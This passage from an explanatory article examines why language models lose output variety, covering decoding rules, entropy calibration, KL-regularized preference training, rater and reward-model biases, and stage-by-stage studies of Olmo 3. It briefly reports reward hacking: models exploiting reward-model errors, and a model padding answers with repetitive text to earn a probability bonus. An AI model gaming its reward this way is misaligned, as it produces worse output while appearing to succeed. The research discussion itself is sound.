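The third experiment compared computer programs. Exact matches between whole programs are too rare to count, so the researchers measured how similar the programs' structures were, ignoring details such as variable names. They fine-tuned the same four models on accepted human solutions to programming problems. The median ratios changed as follows:

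| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b-it | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 1.64 | 0.97 |

Before fine-tuning, both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did. These figures exclude programs with syntax errors, a serious gap for Qwen3.5-4B because only 13.5% of its programs were usable at that stage.

All four models had already been through post-training, so their poor starting ratios are not evidence about next-token prediction. The experiments do show that more next-token training, on suitable data, can restore variety. They show less about the rare details whose loss critics most regret, because the collision ratio squares probabilities, which gives small ones almost no weight. The model that puts desert rain at 0.1% understates its probability tenfold, yet has a collision ratio of only 1.02.

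### How a program picks a token

Even a model with perfect probabilities can produce dull text if the decoding rule favours the most likely words. Suppose a model has written "He opened the case and found a" and has four candidates for the next word. The table shows the chance of each, in per cent, under several common decoding rules.

| Rule | letter | ring | key | trumpet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
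| Plain draw | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Greedy | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 68 | 25 | 6 | 1 |
| Temperature 2 | 38 | 29 | 21 | 12 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 53 | 32 | 16 | 0 |

A *temperature* of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature below 1 favours the most likely word even more, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. *Nucleus* sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A newer rule, *min-p*, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. With a fraction of one fifth, it would keep everything here except the trumpet.

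*Beam search* looks for a whole text with a high probability. It keeps several partial texts at once, extends each by one token, and retains only the most probable results. This can find a more probable text than greedy decoding, which may pick a likely first word that has only unlikely continuations. Translation systems have long used beam search, and it seems natural to assume that a good model's most probable text will be good too.

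### The most probable text is not a typical one

A weighted coin shows why that assumption fails. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and is flipped 100 times. The single most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about 110 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 70 heads and 30 tails. Yet the chance of 100 heads is only about 1 in 3 quadrillion. There are so many sequences with around 70 heads that the number of heads falls between 60 and 80 about 98% of the time.

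These sequences are called *typical*, and we can identify them by their average surprisal. The coin's entropy is 0.88 bits per flip, and a sequence with 70 heads has exactly that average surprisal. The all-heads sequence averages only 0.51 bits per flip, so it is too predictable to be typical. By the *asymptotic equipartition property*, the average surprisal of sequences from such a source almost certainly approaches the entropy as the sequences get longer.

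Words in a text, unlike coin flips, depend on one another. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025) prove a version of the law for language models that doesn't need independence. At each step, the next-token distribution has its own entropy. If the program draws each token from that distribution, the average surprisal of a long text will almost certainly be close to the average of these entropies. The result held in tests on two open models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

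So a model that draws from its own probabilities doesn't drift towards its most probable text. Mudireddy and colleagues also prove that a model's typical texts are a vanishingly small share of all grammatical ones. For the coin, the sequences with 60 to 80 heads are only about 3% of all possible sequences. The proof requires little more than that some sentences are more probable than others, which is just as true of human writers, so it doesn't show that models' writing is more uniform than people's.

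The same researchers used Llama to measure the entropy of an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland*. It averaged 0.11 bits per token because the model had memorised the book and could predict nearly every word, however strange that word is to a first-time reader.

### Dull loops and wild nonsense

Probable text became a practical problem in 2019, when OpenAI's GPT-2 could first write passable articles. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave the model the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search produced a sentence about a study by the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, then repeated the university's name over and over. Sampling from the full distribution produced text about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros", followed by a remark about lunch.

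They found separate causes for the loops and the nonsense. The loops came from feedback. Each time a phrase appears, the model assigns a higher probability to repeating it, so a rule that maximises probability stays in the loop. The nonsense came from what they called the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together get more probability than they should. Over a long text, plain random sampling will eventually pick one of them, and the model then has to continue from that strange token.

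To compare the rules, Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens and computed their perplexity with GPT-2 itself. Text from beam search had a much lower perplexity than human text, and text from plain draws had a higher one. Nucleus sampling, which they introduced in this paper, came closest to the human level. They preferred it to top-k because the number of reasonable next words changes with the context. A small k drops most of the hundreds of words that could follow "She bought a", while a large k allows unsuitable words after "the United States of", where essentially only one word fits.

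In some translation systems, maximising probability produces no text at all, because the most probable output is an empty translation. An empty translation requires only one token, the one that ends the text. If the model gives that token a probability of 2%, the empty translation is more probable than a sensible 20-token translation in which every token has a probability of 80%, since 0.8^20 is about 1.2%.

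In *Locally Typical Sampling* (2023), Meister, Pimentel and colleagues turned the idea behind the coin example into a decoding rule. They argued that people who want to communicate efficiently avoid words that carry very little information as well as words that carry far too much. When they scored human text with language models, the surprisal of each word tended to be near the entropy of the distribution at that point. Their rule therefore ranks tokens by how close their surprisal is to the entropy and keeps the closest ones until their probabilities add up to a set total.

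In the example above, the entropy is 1.65 bits. The surprisal of "ring" is 1.74 bits, of "letter" 1 bit, of "key" 2.74 bits and of "trumpet" 4.32 bits. With a total of 0.2, the rule keeps only "ring" and rejects "letter", the most probable word, as too predictable. With a total of 0.95, it keeps the same three words as nucleus sampling.

The rule helped modestly. Most of its settings kept repetition in stories near the human level, while many settings of top-k and nucleus sampling did not. Readers rated the stories about the same under every rule. For news summaries, where the source article fixes most of the content, beam search got the highest ratings. The dullness that comes from maximising probability is mainly a problem when the writer is free to choose much of the content.

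### Base models have too much surprise

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested whether better models than the small GPT-2 have a more reliable tail. The study used base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens, with each token drawn from the model's unmodified probabilities. The researchers compared the model's entropy at each step of this generated text with its average surprisal on human text at the same position. The two would be equal if the model's uncertainty were accurate.

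Average surprisal stayed flat or fell slightly from beginning to end of human text, while entropy kept rising in the models' own text. Larger models were hardly better than small ones at stories and encyclopedia articles, though they improved moderately at code. Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model of learning. Language contains so many rare words and ideas that some will appear only once in the training data, however large it is. If a model produces one of these, it has few examples of what should follow, and it continues the text badly. At the rate their theory predicts for stories, cutting the error to a tenth would take about ten billion times as much data.

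This is strong evidence against the idea that next-word prediction makes models too predictable. When base models sample from their own probabilities, their text is too unpredictable. But much of the extra surprise is noise, like Weaver's undesirable uncertainty, and the obvious way to suppress it is to lower the temperature or cut off the tail. Doing so also suppresses any good but unusual words in the tail. Cao and colleagues prove that adjusting each token's probability according to how much entropy is likely to follow it could, in principle, make a model's output less random without losing coverage of human text, but they consider the procedure impractical.

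### Good words among the bad

Cutting off the least probable tokens would do little damage if the good tokens were all among the most probable. Banayeeanzade and colleagues, whose experiment with GPT-5.5 repeatedly produced "Valparaíso", examined whether they are. They call a model *order calibrated* if every valid token (one that can lead to an acceptable answer) is at least as probable as every invalid one.

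In one test, Qwen3.5-35B was writing a very short story that began with "In". The researchers forced it to continue with tokens it had ranked very low, then let it finish by always picking the most likely token. A language model judged the results. The top-ranked token led to a story set in 2045. The 507th turned "In" into "Inebriated" and led to a sentence about a streetlamp and "the scent of rain on hot asphalt", which got full marks. The 508th was a Chinese word that spoiled the sentence. "Eco-Station", ranked 10,002nd, also got full marks, as did "Darth", ranked 35,007th, which led to Darth Vader's castle. The judge agreed with human labels only about 81% of the time, but it is still hard to see how any cut-off could keep the good continuations and exclude the bad ones ranked between them.

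The team then repeated the test over three consecutive tokens and found that the problem got worse with each step. They also proved that such losses accumulate. A position is *hard* if any cut-off that lets in almost no invalid tokens must also exclude a fixed share of the valid continuations. If a text has m hard positions and the cut-off rule's output must be valid with high probability, the share of valid texts the rule can produce shrinks exponentially with m.

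For example, suppose a text has 50 hard positions, and at each one a rule that keeps its loss of validity below about 1% must discard at least 10% of the valid continuations. If 90% of finished texts have to be valid, the rule can exceed that 1% loss at only about ten positions. At the other 40 it must discard at least 10% each time, which leaves at most about 1.5% of the valid texts (0.9^40). Small losses at each step therefore add up to exclude at least 98% of the valid texts.

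The theorem assumes the decoder picks each token it keeps with equal probability. Real decoders sample tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so an unlikely invalid token does less harm than the theorem implies, but an unlikely valid token is also rarely chosen.

The study covers 14 models. In a comparison of nine sizes of Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, the larger ones sorted valid from invalid tokens only slightly better. When the researchers held the valid share of kept tokens at 80%, larger models did not reliably recover more of the valid continuations. The researchers also tried an ideal filter that kept only tokens already judged valid, applying it to just the first two tokens of each answer. Variety rose to 0.40 on a scale where 0 means that all answers have the same meaning, compared with 0.33 for the best top-k setting and 0.25 for nucleus sampling. Results varied a lot between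 tasks, so the gain over top-k is uncertain.

### Why raising the temperature is not a cure

A model can rank every valid token above the invalid ones and still use only a few of the valid ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call this a failure of *shape calibration*. In the distributions they examined, probability fell steeply over the first few tokens and then declined very slowly. They define *diversity* as the effective number of valid answers the model uses, divided by the number that exist. The effective number is e raised to the entropy, in nats, of the model's distribution over valid answers. If a model asked for a random digit outputs 7 half the time and each of the other nine digits equally often the rest of the time, the effective number is 6 out of 10, so its diversity is 0.6.

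Raising the temperature evens out the valid tokens, but it also feeds the tail. Suppose the ten digits are the model's top ten tokens, and each token on its list has 63% of the probability of the one before it. The table shows what happens when the temperature doubles:

| Temperature | One digit valid | Diversity, one digit | All of ten digits valid | Diversity, ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
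| 1 | 99% | 56% | 90% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% | 35% | 15% |

At the lower temperature, the model nearly always follows the instruction but uses a tiny part of the possible sequences. At the higher one, it is more varied, and about two answers in three contain something that isn't a digit. The team's second theorem makes this general for distributions of this shape. If a share of at least 1 − ε of the answers must be valid, then

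diversity ≤ e^(−m·c(ε)),

where m is the number of positions with more than one valid token. As ε gets close to zero, c(ε) approaches ln 2, so each such position at least halves the diversity. Ten of them leave no more than about a thousandth.

Tests with known sets of valid answers agreed with the theory. When Olmo-3-7B-Instruct had to produce two, three or four random digits, the trade-off between validity and diversity got steeper with length. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, the researchers tried a cut-off based on how many tokens were valid at each step, but not on which ones. With a suitable temperature, it gave perfect validity and diversity, because the model had ranked all the valid tokens first. The ordinary rules had failed because they cut in the wrong place. When the digits also had to meet a condition on their sum, even this cut-off did not achieve both,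 because valid and invalid tokens were mixed together in the ranking.

These results don't show that next-word training is the cause. Several of the key tests used chat models, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues leave open how much each stage of training contributes. Under their standard, unlike under cross-entropy, all valid answers are equally desirable, which makes sense for a random digit but less so for a story. If people asked for a random digit favour 7, a perfect predictor of people will favour it too, and will fail this test because its predictions are accurate.

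### How much greedy decoding explains

In an essay on semantic ablation, Nastruzzi blames greedy decoding. Experiments by Holtzman and colleagues partly support this, showing that rules that maximise probability make open-ended text dull and repetitive. An application that runs its model at a temperature of zero is in effect using greedy decoding, so it will always choose the letter over the trumpet.

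Milder rules also remove surprising words. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 excludes up to 5% of the probability at each step. If the model's probabilities were accurate, human writers would choose an excluded token up to once in every 20 tokens, or about ten times in a 200-token passage. Some of those tokens would be misprints, but others would be surprising words that critics want to keep, such as "flugelhorn" or "goat". This loss comes from decoding, because the rule excludes improbable words whether they are good or bad.

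But greedy decoding can't explain why the answers concentrated on Valparaíso. With the same prompt and model, it should give the same city every time, whether the model gave that city a probability of 90% or 2%. GPT-5.5 ran at its default temperature, and its replies varied a little among a small set of cities, so some part of the process was random. Changing the decoding rule would not remove a concentration that is already in the model's probabilities, and a higher temperature would bring in invalid answers along with the cities the model rarely names.

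Next-word prediction also does not seem to cause the concentration. Cao and colleagues found that base models had too much entropy. Instruction-tuned versions, which had gone through post-training, had less, and the largest had too little. The tuned versions also predicted human text less well than the base models did. Their post-training included more than next-token prediction, and preference training in particular does not aim to match the frequencies of human text.

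## Why training on human preferences favours the expected answer

In RLHF, one form of preference training, developers show people two answers to the same request, record which one they prefer, and train a *reward model* to predict these choices. The reward model gives each answer y a score R(y). Developers usually assume that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other (the *Bradley–Terry model*):

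chance of preferring a to b = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−[R(a) − R(b)])).

A gap of 0.1 means that people choose the first answer 52.5% of the time, and a gap of 1 means 73%.

A language model trained only for high scores can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a *KL penalty*, which charges the model for moving away from its starting distribution. The training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

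where π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and β is the weight of the penalty. According to the RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture on these methods, the first team to use RLHF on language models chose a target for the divergence and adjusted β automatically to stay near it. Developers who train reasoning models on checkable answers have often dropped the penalty.

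This penalty punishes lost variety only lightly because it is averaged over the model's own answers, rather than over the source's texts like the KL divergence in next-token training. If a model stops giving an answer it used to give 20% of the time, and scales up the rest in proportion, the divergence is only ln(1 ÷ 0.8), or 0.22 nats.

### What perfect training would produce

The objective has an exact solution:

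π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β) ÷ Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, we can rewrite the objective as β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, when π equals π*. DPO aims for the same solution without a separate reward model.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this solution to work out how much variety is left after perfect training. For any two answers, Z cancels:

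π*(a) ÷ π*(b) = [π₀(a) ÷ π₀(b)] × e^([R(a) − R(b)]/β).

Small differences in reward therefore become exponential differences in probability. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to write either of two story openings, and people prefer the first 52.5% of the time, a gap of 0.1. The result depends on β:

| β | Odds of the first opening to the second |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 |
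| 0.01 | 22,026 to 1 |
| 0.001 | more than 2.6 × 10⁴³ to 1 |

At β = 1, the model writes the two openings in the same proportions as people choose them. At lower values, even if only a slight majority of people choose one opening, the model writes it almost every time. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common setting, but its effect depends on the scale of the rewards, because only the reward gap divided by β matters.

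This amplification strengthens Stech's argument about averaged ratings, in which an idiosyncratic passage scores 3.5 and a bland one 4. If those scores were the rewards and β were 0.1, training would multiply the odds in favour of the bland passage by 148.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same solution and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. That is true, but a user would have to ask more than 10⁴³ times to have a good chance of seeing the second opening in the last row of the table.

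The other consequence is that the relative odds of answers with the same reward don't change, whatever the value of β. Suppose a model asked to prove a theorem gives a standard proof 30% of the time, an unusual but correct proof 2% of the time, and a wrong proof otherwise. A checking program gives a reward of 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 0.1, perfect training raises the standard proof to about 94% and the unusual one to about 6%. The unusual proof is now about three times as common as before, but the standard one is still 15 times as likely.

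So the objective itself does not favour expected answers over equally good surprising ones any more than the starting model did, and it can favour a surprising answer if its reward is higher. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, an answer with a reward of 1 starts out about 6.7 times less likely than an answer with a reward of 0.75. It remains less likely when the penalty weight β is 0.15, but becomes more likely when β is 0.10. A weak penalty therefore helps original writing if it gets a higher reward for being better, and harms it if its reward is even slightly lower.

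Some researchers blame the direction of the KL divergence instead. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li and colleagues (2026) call it a neglected key to keeping variety. They replaced the usual penalty with penalties that repeatedly compare the model with its starting answers, and got better results on mathematics and database queries, on the first attempt and within several attempts. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that reversing the divergence changes the shape of the solution but doesn't guarantee variety. By their formula for the reversed penalty, the two openings at β = 0.001 would have odds of about 200 to 1, which is far better than 10⁴³ to 1 but still very lopsided. Equally rewarded answers would again keep their old odds.

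### If raters like familiar text

The formula shows how training can magnify a preference, but not why the preference should be for expected text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this preference comes from the raters. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before and to judge easily processed statements as truer and better. If raters do this too, they will rate familiar text higher than they otherwise would, which Zhang and colleagues call *typicality bias*.

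They measure how familiar a text is by its log-probability under the base model, and assume that the reward has two parts:

R(y) = true quality of y + α ln π₀(y).

Here α is the strength of the bias. (Their version also has an error term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels.) The next step is to put this reward into the solution above. Since e^((α/β) ln π₀(y)) is just π₀(y) raised to the power α/β, the bonus multiplies the starting probability by a power of itself:

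π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × π₀(y)^(α/β) × e^(true quality/β) = π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β).

If several answers are equally good, the quality factor is the same for all of them, so only the power can change their relative odds. The answers keep their starting odds when there is no bias, because the power is then 1. Any positive bias raises the power above 1, which shifts probability from the other answers to the most probable ones. The effect is like lowering the temperature, except that it applies to whole answers and is built into the model's probabilities.

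For example, take three equally good jokes with starting probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the power is 5:

| | Starting probability | Fifth power | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First joke | 0.50 | 0.03125 | 0.92 |
| Second joke | 0.30 | 0.00243 | 0.07 |
| Third joke | 0.20 | 0.00032 | 0.01 |

The average surprisal of a joke falls from 1.49 bits to 0.45, so the jokes become more predictable and more alike, even though no rater thought the first joke was funnier.

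A less expected joke can still become the most likely answer, but the bias means it has to be better by a larger margin. For the third joke to become as likely as the first, its true quality must be higher by (α + β) × ln(0.50 ÷ 0.20), or 0.46. Without the bias, a difference of 0.09 would be enough.

### Do raters have this bias?

Zhang and colleagues tested this with HelpSteer, a collection of model answers rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM-4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When the more probable answer led by one standard deviation, its odds of getting the higher rating were 1.42 to 1.47 times as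 high as with no lead. When the researchers instead used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

The result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality. One may be clearer, more complete or closer to what the user asked, and a base model may give it a higher probability for the same reasons that people like it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that improbable text is often defective, so any test of a preference for novelty has to hold the value of the text fixed. The HelpSteer test holds only correctness fixed, so it shows that raters favour probable text among equally correct answers, but not that they favour it because it is familiar.

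The size of α is also hard to interpret because the theory applies it to the log-probability of the whole answer, while the test used the average per token. For a 200-token answer, 0.57 on the average equals about 0.003 on the total. With β = 0.1, the power would then be 1.03, whereas putting 0.57 straight into the formula gives 6.7, which greatly exaggerates the effect. With β = 0.01, the power would be about 1.3, so a bias of the measured size could still matter if the penalty is weak.

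*Verbalized Sampling* reports a broader check of five base models on four sets of preference data. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the alternative 51.6% to 61.7% of the time. This check did not hold correctness fixed, and the preferences in one set came from GPT-4.

None of these tests trained a model on biased ratings to see what would happen. The closest experiment is in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026). The researchers were training a model to follow instructions that a program could check, and added a bonus for answers that the starting model found probable. The results were drastic:

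| | Starting model | After training with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability per token (nats) | −1.50 | −0.68 |
| Response quality | 3.98 | 1.91 |
| Average length (tokens) | 485 | 1,677 |
| Share of two-token sequences that are unique | 0.713 | 0.177 |

A reward for typical text can therefore make a model much more predictable and much worse. But how the model went wrong depended on the form of the bonus, which was based on average log-probability per token. The model could raise that average by adding repetitive text, much like the loops that Holtzman and colleagues got from beam search. A bonus for total log-probability would have penalised the extra length. The experiment's designers also chose the bonus themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how large the bias is in real ratings.

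### When the reward model is worse than the raters

People's ratings reach the language model through the reward model, which can add biases of its own. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested five suspected biases: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For example, a specific answer about the benefits of exercise might mention that it reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. A vague answer would list broad benefits, such as that exercise "helps with weight" and "supports health".

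For each feature, the team collected 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each, exaggerating the feature. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to remove the feature. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than one rewrite with the original, reduces the risk that the scores reflect a side effect of rewriting. Four reward models scored both versions, three chatbots judged them, and three people voted on each pair. Most questions in the vagueness test were real ones about research on language technology, where a vague answer is plainly a fault.

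The reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on vagueness and on jargon, which is worse than chance, but only about 15% of the time on list formatting. The chatbots also favoured vague answers much more than people did. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

The training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the data behind all four reward models, when only one answer had a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. A reward model could learn such a pattern as a shortcut and rely on it too heavily. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added comparisons in which a jargon-filled or vague answer lost, and trained the reward models further, disagreement with people fell by 17.1 percentage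 points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

This is the most direct evidence here on lost specifics, though the team tested reward models, not text written by language models trained with them. If a reward model scores the vague version 0.5 higher and β is 0.1, perfect training would multiply the vague version's odds by 148, even if most people preferred the specific one. The vague answers also tended to cover more points, so the reward models may have been partly rewarding breadth.

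The results only partly fit typicality bias. The reward models overrated vague, general statements, which are probably easier to predict than specific ones. But they also overrated jargon, and a phrase such as "hemodynamic homeostasis" is presumably harder to predict than "healthy blood pressure". The models seem to have learned several cues that go with good answers in the training data, and predictability may be just one of them.

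### Popular answers get more practice

Even with a perfect reward, the model may lose variety on the way to the solution. During reinforcement learning, a model learns from the answers it happens to produce, so a common answer gets more updates than a rare one. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this in a simplified learner with one adjustable number for each possible answer. Without a KL penalty, the odds between two answers change at the rate

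change in ln(p(a) ÷ p(b)) = p(a) × A(a) − p(b) × A(b).

A is the *advantage*, an answer's reward minus the current average reward. In the theorem example, the average reward at the start is 0.32, so both correct proofs have an advantage of 0.68. The rate is 0.30 × 0.68 − 0.02 × 0.68, or about 0.19. This is positive, so the standard proof moves further ahead of the unusual one even though both earn the same reward. The standard proof is then even more common, which increases its lead in the next round.

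With a KL penalty, the collapse that Sinha and colleagues call inevitable need not happen, because the full objective has a single best solution, at which the odds are still 15 to 1. The penalty pulls the model back towards those odds, and the result depends on how strong the penalty is and how long training runs. Without a penalty, every mixture of the two correct proofs scores equally well on the objective, so the mixture the model ends up with depends on the path training takes. The drift slows as wrong answers disappear, because the advantages of the correct ones approach zero.

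One experiment trained a program to navigate a grid with two equally rewarded destinations. Thirty-five paths led to the first and seven to the second, so the program would have reached the second one time in six if all paths had stayed equally likely. Trained with GRPO, a widely used method that compares a group of attempts at the same task, it found both destinations early on but ended up going to the first nearly every time. An idea that can be worded in many ways may have a similar advantage in language.

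Sinha and colleagues' correction is to divide each reward by how often the answer appears in the group, so that popular answers no longer gain from their popularity. With this change, the grid program kept visiting both destinations. They also trained a small Gemma model on three kinds of puzzle with many valid solutions, and measured what share of the solutions it could find:

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with the correction |
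|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures | 32% | 90% |
| Logical formulas | 9.5% | 61% |

The correction clearly helps, but because it directly favours rare answers, it would help even if ordinary training only preserved the starting odds. It is also hard to apply to prose. Two essays almost never match exactly, as puzzle solutions can, so someone would first have to decide which essays count as the same answer.

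### Telling the explanations apart

All these mechanisms can operate together. Raters or reward models may slightly favour expected text, a small β magnifies that preference, and the extra practice that common answers get can take the model further still. Zhang and colleagues argue that biased ratings would reduce variety even with a perfect reward model and perfect training. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the objective would do so even without biased ratings, and they propose a change to the rewards, called MARA, to even out the good answers. These claims do not conflict, but the mechanisms predict different results when the training changes:

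| Change | Biased ratings | Objective | Extra practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program gives all correct answers the same reward | No bias to magnify | Correct answers keep their odds | Common correct answers pull ahead |
| Developers remove the bonus for familiar text | Variety improves | Other reward gaps still grow | Little change |
| Developers repeat the training with different random draws | Same favourite | Same favourite | Favourite may change |

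GX-Chen and colleagues ran an experiment that combines the first and last rows. They asked a small Qwen model for a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. Across several values of β and several sets of random draws, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one of the numbers. No human ratings were involved, so typicality bias cannot be the cause. Most runs settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. But the runs that settled on 2 can't have reached the solution of the objective, where 1 would still be more likely. Chance differences early in training, magnified by extra practice, are a better explanation.

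A program can't check whether a story is good, so this result is weak evidence about how much biased ratings matter for creative requests. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* offers some indirect evidence. It found that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how strongly the model favours predictable writing when it acts as a judge. This is consistent with the objective and extra practice making the writing more predictable, but also with training magnifying a small bias in the ratings.

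DPO usually learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, so it does not train more often on answers the model is already likely to give. If the model's answers still become much less varied, the cause must be the pairs or the objective. Training two copies of the model on the same prompts, one with ordinary pairs and one with pairs whose two answers are about equally probable under the base model, would show how much of the lost variety comes from a preference for familiar text.

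## Experiments that trace where variety is lost and try to restore it

The writer Janus reported mode collapse in assistant models in 2022. In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning and found that RLHF reduced variety, both among answers to one prompt and among answers to different prompts. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) point out that earlier studies did not separate the effect of a training method from the effect of the data used with it.

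### One family of models, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, whose developers released the model as it stood after every stage of training. All 13 have 7 billion parameters and come from the same base model:

- *Base* (one version) has had no post-training.
- *Think* (three versions, one after each stage) reasons at length before it answers. Its fine-tuning used about 2.3 million worked answers from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
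- *Instruct* (three versions) answers directly. Its fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.
- *RL-Zero* (six versions) went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

Each version wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from summaries and computer programs to short stories and questions about contested values. To measure variety in meaning, the researchers had a program convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content (an *embedding*), and then averaged the distance between all 120 pairs. A score of 0 means that all 16 answers have the same meaning. The table shows what each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's score:

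| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest losses of variety. Preference training then removed a further 23% from Instruct but only 4% from Think, which had much less left.

Instruct's fine-tuning began with a model that had already lost 62%, so its figure of −38 means the broader examples brought back 24 percentage points. More training with the same next-token objective could therefore restore some of the lost variety.

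For stories, the score fell from 0.54 to 0.20 in both Think and Instruct. By a related measure, the base model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, and the final models' stories to about 2.6. An AI judge preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. AI judges may also favour predictable prose, but a margin that large probably partly reflects a real improvement in quality.

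All versions ran at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. The results are a fair comparison between versions, but they don't show the most variety each can produce.

### More varied wording, fewer ideas

Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety in wording, by counting how many different short sequences of tokens the 16 answers contained. For stories, this score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while variety in meaning fell by almost two-thirds. This is like writing 16 stories about the same lighthouse keeper in different words. A researcher who measured only wording would have concluded that post-training made the stories more varied.

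Part of the rise may come from less repetition within each answer, which also affects the count. Base models at a low temperature tend to fall into the loops that Holtzman and colleagues described. A model that stops looping will use more distinct phrases even if its stories become more alike.

Variety in meaning fell most in the tasks where people most want a range of views. Think lost 78% of its variety on questions about contested values and 79% on a test built around popular misconceptions. The researchers also measured whether answers to the same question contradicted each other. On the values questions, Think's answers still did on balance, while Instruct's did not. The researchers could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected different points of view or mere inconsistency.

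### How much of the loss is wrong answers

Variety that comes from wrong answers is not worth keeping. A model that answers the same sum with 12, 15 and 40 is more varied than one that always gives the right answer. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement using only correct answers on the six tasks where a program could check them. If the loss of variety came entirely from removing mistakes, it would disappear when only correct answers were compared.

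| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tasks) | 57–64% |
| Short Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Removing wrong answers explains most of the loss of variety in code, less than half of it in mathematics, and little of it in following instructions. The HumanEval figure may be too low, because measures designed for code suggested that Think's correct programs were quite similar in structure.

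This narrowing weakens voting, a common way to get better results by asking a model the same question many times and taking the most frequent answer. Voting helps only if the attempts differ. Karouzos and colleagues compared two versions of a model that each solved about 49% of algebra problems on the first attempt. The one with twice as much variety among its correct answers gained 15 percentage points from voting, and the other gained 7. On the test of popular misconceptions, voting made every model worse because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

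The same split doesn't work for stories or questions of value, which have no list of correct answers. Some of the base model's variety on these tasks must also consist of failures, such as stories that drift from the prompt, but the study doesn't estimate how much.

### Whether the training data is to blame

Think and Instruct were trained with the same three methods but on different data, and they lost variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data matters as well as the method. Fine-tuning teaches a model to match its examples, and two similar models wrote all of Think's examples, so a model that matches them well will produce equally narrow text.

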